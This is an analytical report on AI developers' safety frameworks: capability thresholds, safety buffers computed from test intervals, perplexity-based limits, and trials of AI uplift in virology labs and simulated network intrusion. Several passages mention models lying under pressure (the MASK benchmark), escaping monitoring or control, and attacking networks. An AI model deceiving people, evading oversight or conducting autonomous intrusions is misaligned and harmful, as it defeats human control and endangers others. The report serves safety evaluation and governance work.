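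Anthropic counts its threshold as met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of progress doubles, AI is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend points to further acceleration. Doubling the pace more than doubles the yearly gain because gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold improvement in total. A year at double speed would bring two ninefold improvements, or 81-fold in total.

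Anthropic sets its threshold at twice the normal speed and OpenAI at five times, while Google doesn't specify a number. The baselines also differ. OpenAI uses 2024, when AI tools already helped programmers. Anthropic requires double the speed it would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest speed it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

Anthropic revised parts of this definition in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision addressed a case in which progress is steady only because AI makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. If human-led progress would have halved but AI tools restored it to its old speed, AI would have doubled the pace compared with no AI. The threshold would still not be met, because Anthropic wants to detect self-reinforcing progress.

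A test before release can't establish that progress has sped up. Google therefore uses information about its own research as well as tests, and reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put significantly more effort than Google into using its models for AI research. Anthropic's threshold also covers acceleration that the company expects but has not yet seen. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected acceleration. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

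### From fixed tests to arguments

Anthropic's first policy came closest to a complete chain from a level of danger to a test score. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the policy grouped the safeguards required at each capability level into AI Safety Levels. The company specified tests in advance, and its board had to approve them.

The best-defined of these tests was also the first to lose its original purpose. The 2023 policy called for stronger safeguards if a model reached the 50% cut-off on the test of its ability to copy and sustain itself. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that this level of ability was not dangerous enough to require those safeguards, and made it a "checkpoint" that led to more testing.

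In the same revision, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance and committed to making a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also dropped its fixed safety buffer and the fixed share of compute for bringing out a model's abilities.

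That argument is reasonable, but accepting it removes a check. If a company announces a cut-off, anyone with the score can see whether its model exceeds it. A company that instead promises a convincing case decides what the case contains, and does so when it already has a finished model to sell.

In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy a dangerous model without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3 separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, because Anthropic fears that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. The safety levels remain only as names for safeguards already in use. For future models, Anthropic considers lists of required controls too rigid and instead asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. It admits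 that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument, and would prefer outside bodies to judge.

Crossing a threshold still has consequences. Outside experts must review Anthropic's risk report if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the report's public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong safety argument. If it has neither such a lead nor strong evidence that its competitors are equally careful, it has not committed to wait.

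Cybersecurity never became a full threshold in Anthropic's policy. Version 2.2 listed it as a capability to investigate, and it is not among the four thresholds in version 3.4. Anthropic still tests for it, but in the September 2026 system card it reports the results separately from the evaluations under its policy. It describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest models yet in cybersecurity, and restricts the public version with filters against hacking requests. Because no published capability threshold connects the test results to the safeguards, readers can't tell which result would have led to stricter safeguards.

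OpenAI has kept more of the fixed approach. It still sets cut-offs in advance, though under its governance framework the final decision rests on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

### Scores written into the policy

Some developers have put benchmark scores into their frameworks. The *AGI Readiness Policy* published in July 2024 by Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, committed the company to introducing a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities if one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. Much like the EU's compute figure, the score was a signal to start investigating. Programming skill is a rough guide to general ability and a poor measure of any particular harm. The threshold also dated quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a score of about 66% for its R1 model.

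xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 made evaluation scores a condition of release. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

These limits are easy to check, but they measure a model's behavior rather than its capability. Refusing 96% of dangerous requests may be enough for a model that knows little biology and far too little for one that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The honesty score is even less closely linked to harm. xAI used it to assess the risk of losing control of an AI system, and a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed.

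In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework that starts from the outcomes to be avoided. It sets red lines for intolerable outcomes and yellow lines for early warning signs. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone and can go into routine use. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. Evaluators place a model by considering its capabilities, the setting in which it will run and the source of the threat. This brings in some of the facts about attackers and defences that capability tests leave out, but it also gives evaluators more to disagree about.

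### What the laws fix

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition in OpenAI's governance framework mentions deaths but not injuries.

That harm counts only if it comes about in certain ways, including expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a model that escapes its developer's or user's control, and a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack in which a gang closely directs the model throughout seems to fall outside the definition, as does damage that builds up over many separate attacks, since the law counts single incidents.

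The law uses the word "material" instead of giving a probability. It also leaves the capability thresholds to the developer. A large developer must publish a framework that describes the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses them. The law sets how large a harm must be to count, and the developer chooses what level of ability would produce it and which tests to run.

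New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set a higher threshold for casualties and about the same one for damage: at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It went beyond disclosure and barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislative leaders agreed to amendments modelled on California's law.

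The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, prescribes what a threshold must look like but sets no number of deaths. Under its chapter on safety and security, signatories define "systemic risk tiers" for each of four risks (weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation). They define the tiers in terms of model capabilities and may add estimates of risk or measures of a model's behaviour. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the company always has a further tier to watch for.

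Companies that sign the Code must also explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin. They choose the levels themselves and can use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable. OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation, which it considers easier to address by monitoring how people use its models.

A company that follows both sets of rules has a harm figure from California and a required form for its thresholds from Europe, but neither set includes a method for getting from one to the other. A company can still combine them easily. OpenAI's governance framework, written for both, has the Californian figure and European tiers. OpenAI reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for weapons, hacking and loss of control, but the tiers contain no probabilities.

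### What surveys can count

METR's December 2025 survey found capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. It also looked for other common elements, such as protection of model weights and conditions for stopping development. A count like this is good evidence of what companies have promised, but it treats a threshold that describes the attacker in detail the same as one that relies on "substantial" uplift.

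In the same month, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, tried to measure the quality of twelve companies' frameworks. They drew up 65 criteria, based on practice in other safety-critical industries, for how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still have scored only 52%.

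Nearly all the companies failed to set numerical limits on risk, and few specified capability levels at which they would pause development. They scored low partly because the SaferAI researchers hold AI developers to a standard that nuclear and aviation companies worked out over decades, with far better data.

Both surveys are now partly out of date because they came before Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 and Google's tracked levels. Policy texts can also lag behind what companies do. According to Constantin, by the time OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, it had introduced monitoring that added about 20% to its computing costs. A survey of the April 2025 text would have missed this monitoring.

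Agreement between frameworks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies read each other's work. If nine companies had independently concluded that capability thresholds were the right tool, or that one should be set at help for people with basic scientific training, their agreement would be a reason to trust those conclusions. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its five criteria, and notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Google lists both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies among the texts that informed its own. Regulators in other industries borrowed their risk limits in much the same way.

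Even a perfect score would not show that a company had chosen good tests. The company could define harm in deaths per year, name the attacker, publish its cut-off and promise to stop if a model exceeded it, yet use a test on which dangerous models score below that cut-off. Another company with a vague policy may employ careful evaluators who choose good tests. Telling the two apart requires evidence about models, the people who use them and the attacks that follow, which the policies alone cannot provide.

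## Warning levels below the critical level

Models improve between tests, and the tests contain errors, so a company that waits for a score at the critical level before it acts may find that its models have been dangerous for months. Google therefore runs what it calls "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, though not below its less severe tracked levels. An alert threshold is only useful if the safety buffer between it and the critical level is large enough to cover both the test errors and the improvement between tests.

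### What the buffer has to cover

The buffer must cover any growth in capability between two assessments. A model that scores just below the alert threshold triggers no response, and the developer may not test again for three months. By then, the developer may have a much stronger model. Testing also takes time. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), automated benchmarks take days, while closer tests of a model near a threshold can take a couple of weeks, or longer if they find something worrying.

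The gap between the warning level and the critical level must also cover ability that the testers failed to bring out. Poor prompts, faulty tools or a small token budget (the amount of text a model may produce while working) can all lower a score. Such errors mostly lead testers to underestimate a model, because they are more likely to miss an ability than to bring out one that the model lacks.

Even if the testers do everything right, better tools or fine-tuning may later make the same model more capable. The Frontier Model Forum suggests either making the buffer large enough to allow for this or treating a test result as valid for a limited time. An expiry date does little for a model with published weights, because the developer can't withdraw them, so the buffer has to cover whatever users may achieve with the model for years.

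These later gains can be large. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would have had the same effect as such techniques. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

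Newer figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet did almost equally well in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out a wider gap at OpenAI, where GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 after roughly equal pretraining results. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. An attacker using a model through a website can't retrain it like this, so these gains are closer to what a well-funded group could achieve with published or stolen weights.

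Scores also vary by chance, especially on tests with few tasks. A developer can reduce this noise by adding tasks and repeating each one more often, but that would not fix a weakness in its prompts. Good tasks are becoming scarcer as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

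Finally, the developer needs time to prepare safeguards. It could leave this time out of the buffer for misuse by the public if it were truly willing to hold back a finished model until the safeguards were ready. But thieves may steal the weights during training, and a model that can act on its own may do harm inside the company before release, so safeguards against these dangers have to be ready before the model is finished.

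### How policies have specified buffers

The first frameworks measured buffers in effective compute, the computing power a developer would have needed to train a model without its improved methods. If a developer doubles its computing power and finds a method that is twice as efficient, its effective compute rises fourfold.

Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It set a sixfold buffer so that training could safely continue during the tests. A fourfold rise leaves a factor of 1.5 of that buffer. In Anthropic's later example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, and at that rate a factor of 1.5 is about two months of progress. This is a very small margin to cover weak elicitation, noise and the preparation of safeguards.

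In its first framework, from May 2024, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised an adequate buffer without specifying its size. A sixfold increase between two tests would have used up all of a buffer the size of Anthropic's.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies that trail the leading developers, requires a new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every six months. It also requires the developer to publish two scores for each dangerous capability. If a model scores below the first, the developer is confident that it lacks the capability. The second is the developer's best estimate of how a model with the capability would score. Publishing both scores shows how much room the developer has left for errors in the test.

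METR handles increases in model size separately. Before training a larger model, the developer must argue that it will not cross a threshold without the necessary safeguards in place, and a third party must approve the argument. This is stricter than a fixed buffer, but it relies on predicting what the larger model will be able to do, and the Frontier Model Forum still considers such predictions unreliable.

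Google's current framework has no figure for the interval or the buffer. A new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release. Later versions get another only if they are materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the case for accepting their risk. The buffer has to last until the next full assessment, whose date depends on the release schedule. Google may test more often or adjust its alerts if progress outpaces the buffer. A company with good internal forecasts could make this work well, but outsiders can't check whether the buffer is large enough.

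The EU's Code of Practice doesn't set a size for its safety margin either, but it lists what the margin has to allow for, including improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation, and safeguards that people get around or switch off. Most buffers don't allow for safeguard failure because the alert comes before the safeguards are in place. Safeguard failure matters more once a developer relies on safeguards to release a model above the threshold.

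### A buffer in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer sets its critical level at the ability to complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. The length of the tasks its models can complete doubles every four months, and the developer tests them every three months. It allows a factor of 1.5 for weak elicitation and another 1.5 for noise, so a model's true ability may be 2.25 times its score.

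In three months, ability grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. The alert threshold therefore belongs at 16 / (1.7 × 2.25), or about 4.2 hours. If safeguards take another four months to prepare, ability doubles once more in that time, and the threshold falls to about 2.1 hours. In general,

alert threshold = critical level / (e × n × 2^((t + s)/d))

where e and n are the allowances for elicitation and noise, t is the time between tests, s is the time needed for safeguards, and d is the doubling time.

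Suppose a model scores just under 2.1 hours. In the worst case, its true ability is about 4.8 hours. Three months later, the developer's newest model is at 8 hours and triggers the alert. The developer then spends four months on safeguards and finishes them as its models reach 16 hours.

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the version with four months for safeguards.

| Change | Alert threshold |
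|---|---|
| None | 2.1 hours |
| Later tools add a further factor of 1.5 | 1.4 hours |
| Tests are 6 months apart instead of 3 | 1.3 hours |
| Safeguards take 8 months instead of 4 | 1.1 hours |
| Weak elicitation hides a factor of 3 instead of 1.5 | 1.1 hours |
| Ability doubles every 2 months instead of 4 | 0.6 hours |

If a developer still has to build its safeguards, the doubling time has the largest effect on the threshold. Halving it squares the growth factor, from about 3.4 to about 11. If the safeguards are ready, the developer looks only three months ahead, and the elicitation allowance matters more. Doubling the allowance then lowers the threshold from 4.2 hours to 2.1, while halving the doubling time lowers it to 2.5. Such a developer should worry more about what its testers might miss than about the pace of progress.

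An alert at 0.6 hours would be nearly useless, because ordinary models would trigger it. The developer would do better to shorten the delays. If it builds the safeguards in advance and tests every month, it can set the alert at 5 hours, even if ability doubles every two months.

Multiplying the two error allowances guards against both worst cases occurring together, which may not happen. If both errors were random and independent, they could be combined into a factor of about 1.8, which would move the alert from 2.1 hours to 2.7. However, that method suits noise better than elicitation, which nearly always underestimates capability.

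### When growth speeds up

Developers have to estimate the doubling time from past models, and past trends have broken several times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous writer, covers progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. An industry-wide growth rate would have been wrong for both companies, at different times.

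The trend in pretraining changed more sharply. OpenAI published results for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the company's models have improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025. Capability did not accelerate nearly as much, according to Radar Digital, and researchers disagree about why.

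Even a doubling in the rate of progress would make the buffer in the example too short. Suppose the developer keeps its alert at 2.1 hours, but ability starts to double every two months. In the worst case, one model scores just below the alert, and its successor reaches about 13.5 hours by the next test. The alert then comes about two weeks before the critical level, but the safeguards take four months.

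### The unit of distance

A developer also has to choose a unit for the buffer. Hours of human work suit tasks that a model can do alone, but help with a biological weapon has no obvious equivalent unit. Compute seemed a good general unit in 2023, because a company knows how much it plans to use before training starts and larger models were predictably better.

Training compute has since become a worse proxy for capability. Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, disclosed at the same time that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning, and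 worries that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters would miss such models.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models. Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵, the threshold the EU already uses. That would bring more models under the rules, but the threshold would still measure training compute rather than capability. If methods keep improving, models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations will eventually be as capable as those above that threshold are now.

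Effective compute counts better methods, but someone has to estimate how much each method improves efficiency. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that the improvement can depend on the size of the model. In an example with made-up numbers, one technique improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer that measured the technique only on small models would greatly underestimate how much of its buffer it had used.

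OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity as a common measure to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A model that always narrows the choice to two equally likely tokens has a perplexity of two, and a better predictor has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called loss.

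Pachocki also proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would agree not to cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 but does not predict which ones. Such a limit would work like an alert threshold with no critical level above it. It may be a good point to pause and examine a model, but nobody can say how far it is from a dangerous ability in biology or hacking.

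Perplexity has advantages as an early signal. It changes smoothly, and developers can measure it during training, before a model is ready for ordinary tests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that they can also measure it on scientific texts or other specialised material. But OpenAI's published figures were measured on its own code, and may be a poor indicator of a model's knowledge of viruses.

The main weakness of perplexity is that it misses everything after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. An alert based on perplexity would not have triggered while OpenAI's models learned to reason through long problems. In 2026 it would have overstated progress, showing a sevenfold acceleration that capability tests didn't match.

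Figures from different companies also need adjusting before they can be compared. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one splits it into 125 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.8 and about 0.63. Only the second appears to have fallen below a limit of 0.7. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are easy.

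Cheating is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. A limit also lets companies accumulate better methods that they aren't yet allowed to use, so capability could jump when someone lifts or breaks the limit. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as part of a wider set of limits because it would slow development now.

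For an alert threshold, it is better to measure distance from the critical level in the capability itself, wherever a usable test exists, and then convert that distance into months. Developers can use compute and perplexity to decide when to test sooner than planned. Anthropic's counterproposal also shifts towards direct tests. According to Radar Digital, it would combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they can escape monitoring and how much they contribute to developing new systems.

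### Moving an alert after a model reaches it

An alert threshold isn't much of a commitment if the company can raise it whenever a model reaches it. Google's framework allows this if the model's risk remains acceptable and its capabilities "remain distant" from the critical level, but it doesn't define "distant". This matters in practice because some Gemini models have already reached alert thresholds.

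A fixed alert would sometimes be worse. The original threshold is based on guesses about growth, elicitation and noise, and a developer learns more about all three as it tests. In the example, suppose a model scores 3 hours, above the alert at 2.1. The testers spend a month trying better tools and find that weak elicitation had lowered the score by at most a factor of 1.1. They also add enough tasks to cut the noise allowance to 1.25. With these inputs, the same formula gives an alert of about 3.5 hours. This change is sound because the critical level and the method haven't changed and the new inputs come from evidence.

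Suppose the developer learns nothing new but raises the alert to 4 hours because 3 is still far from 16. The original alert was even further from 16, and the developer chose it for that reason. The model's true ability could be 6.75 hours, which would put the critical level about five months away. Safeguards started now would be ready a month before then, but if the developer waits three months for the next test before starting, they will be two months late. The model is far enough from the critical level only if reaching it would take longer than waiting for the next test and then building the safeguards.

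A developer could also justify raising the alert threshold by claiming that progress has slowed. That claim needs especially good evidence when a model has just reached the current threshold. If the developer raises the threshold after each new model, it no longer works as a warning, even if each increase looked reasonable.

It helps to write down the calculation before the test. The Frontier Model Forum says preregistration, in which testers record their methods and scoring criteria in advance, helps prevent them from changing the criteria to suit the result. It also warns that testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it, so a rigid plan can commit them to a bad test. A developer could correct such mistakes and publish the old alert, the new one and the inputs that changed. Somebody outside the team that wants to release the model should approve the change. Google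 may also lower alerts when progress is faster than expected, and a record of changes in both directions would be some evidence of good faith.

Alerts that come too early also cause problems. If the elicitation in the example was perfect and there was no noise, a model scoring 2.1 hours is almost a year from the critical level. Safeguards built in four months would then be in force more than seven months before anyone needed them. Filters on biology or hacking questions also block vaccine researchers and people who defend networks. Studies with human participants are expensive, and specialists who run one for a distant danger aren't available for a closer one. Staff who have had several false alarms may take the next alert less seriously.

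The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may choose to test more models closely than necessary because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an extra test. This is a good reason to set early alerts that lead to more testing, but a weaker reason to impose every safeguard at once. In the example, the developer could start slow work, such as securing the weights, at 2.1 hours. If filters take only a month to put in place, the developer can wait to add them until a second alert at about 3.6 hours.

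## Controlled experiments: does a test score show the capability?

An alert threshold gives warning only if the score behind it reflects what a model can do. Researchers have checked this in biology, hacking and software development by setting people or models a task closer to the real one and comparing the outcome with the score. In all three fields, short written or automated tests made models look more capable than they proved in longer and messier work. Some of these tests also missed abilities, mostly because testers stopped the models too early.

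### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, is a common proxy for biological risk. Its questions cover practical problems, such as why an experiment has failed, but leave out openly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about an AI model called Beam, reports that the test has 279 questions, 172 of which need images.

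Each question lists several statements, and a person or model must pick out all the true ones. A random answer to a question with five statements has a 1 in 32 chance of being right. Virologists, who could use any source except AI models and colleagues, scored 21.1% on the questions without images. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialities.

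Companies could once help to rule out biological risk by showing that their models did worse than experts on such tests. That argument no longer works because models now beat the experts on most of them (METR, 2026). But a high score doesn't show that a model would help a beginner, who has to ask the right questions, recognise a wrong answer and do the work by hand.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether beginners could get good answers from AI models. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy worked on written questions over two months, alternating between using the models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical training typically did one long computer-based task each, with or without models. Across eight sets of tasks, people with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data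 reasonably well, was 2.63 to 6.87.

Beginners with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that experts had also answered. The models often did even better on their own, so the beginners were failing to use some of the ability that the tests had measured. But the result comes from few people, some of whom had experience writing prompts or evaluating models.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the usual filters against dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model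 the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a list of goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting a beginner's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them.

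The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds almost two-thirds of the time. By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require roughly 250 people in each group.

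The models look somewhat more useful when partial progress is counted. People who had them did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

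Both studies used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models in one study can't explain why accuracy on written questions rose about fourfold while success in the laboratory rose by perhaps 40%. The two ratios measure different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some of the improvement in answering questions doesn't carry over to laboratory work.

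Hong and colleagues offer two explanations, and both may be true. The first is that experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often made mistakes in the DNA assembly task, and people who used them asked for materials sooner but chose the right ones no more often. The second is that the participants may have used the models badly. For example, four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that beginners needed to see how to do things.

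The virology test thus overstated how much these models would help a beginner in the laboratory. It may better predict how much they would help a trained person. In late 2025, OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 propose improvements to laboratory protocols, according to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025). Scientists carried out the proposals and reported the results to the model, which then suggested further changes. These scientists already had the practical skills that the beginners lacked.

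### Single hacking tasks and a whole network

Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden "flag". A real intrusion requires dozens of such steps in sequence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a 32-step path from a first foothold to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

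In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the network. It solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks but completed the network in only three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed it in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results for both models. The latest figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

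| Model | Completed attempts | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, early 2026 | 0 of 10 each | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
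| Best publicly released closed model by summer 2026 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

With only ten attempts, luck can change the score a lot. If GPT-5.5's true success rate were 3%, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about a quarter of the time. At 56%, the attacker would almost certainly succeed at least once. Even the difference between two completions and six is weak evidence that one model is better, because two equally capable models would produce a gap at least that large about 17% of the time, by a standard exact test. They would produce a gap as large as zero to six much less often.

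The same problem affects any cut-off based on a few attempts. In the invented ransomware example, a model met the cut-off if it completed the network in at least two of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% would meet it 26% of the time. A model with a true success rate of 30% would miss it 15% of the time, and the developer might then wrongly clear it.

More attempts would fix this fairly cheaply. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full attempt at about $85 for two older Claude models. At that price, 100 attempts would cost about $8,500, and if 20 of them were completed, the interval would narrow to between 13% and 29%. Measuring partial progress also helps. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, a difference that completions alone show less clearly.

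The network results suggest that short tasks overstate how well models can sustain a long attack. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, but on the network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is about three months older than Opus 4.6. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on. Still, small failure rates add up over a long chain of steps. If all 32 steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attack, a model would need to succeed at more than 96% of steps to finish three attempts in ten. In real attempts, a model can often retry a failed step, so the required success rate is lower.

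Results on the network overstate how well a model would do against a well-defended company. Nobody is watching for intruders, setting off an alarm has no consequences for the model, and the designers made sure that a path to the end exists and gave the model its initial access. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's single completion only that it can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

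*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests now need human defenders who can detect an attack and respond. Such tests cost much more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. For now, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) measures capability on the undefended network to estimate harm, but warns that this does not directly estimate the success of real attacks.

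### What a larger budget reveals

Hacking tests can also make a model look weaker than it is, because testers limit how many tokens it may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the 32-step network when allowed fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who set the limit at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for models that finish more than half the time with 100 million. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million.

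The effect also appears on shorter tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were first solved when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. An attempt at the larger budget cost about $10 on average, which a criminal could easily afford. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a developer had set its cut-off at 20%, this model would fall below it with the smaller budget but could exceed it with the larger one.

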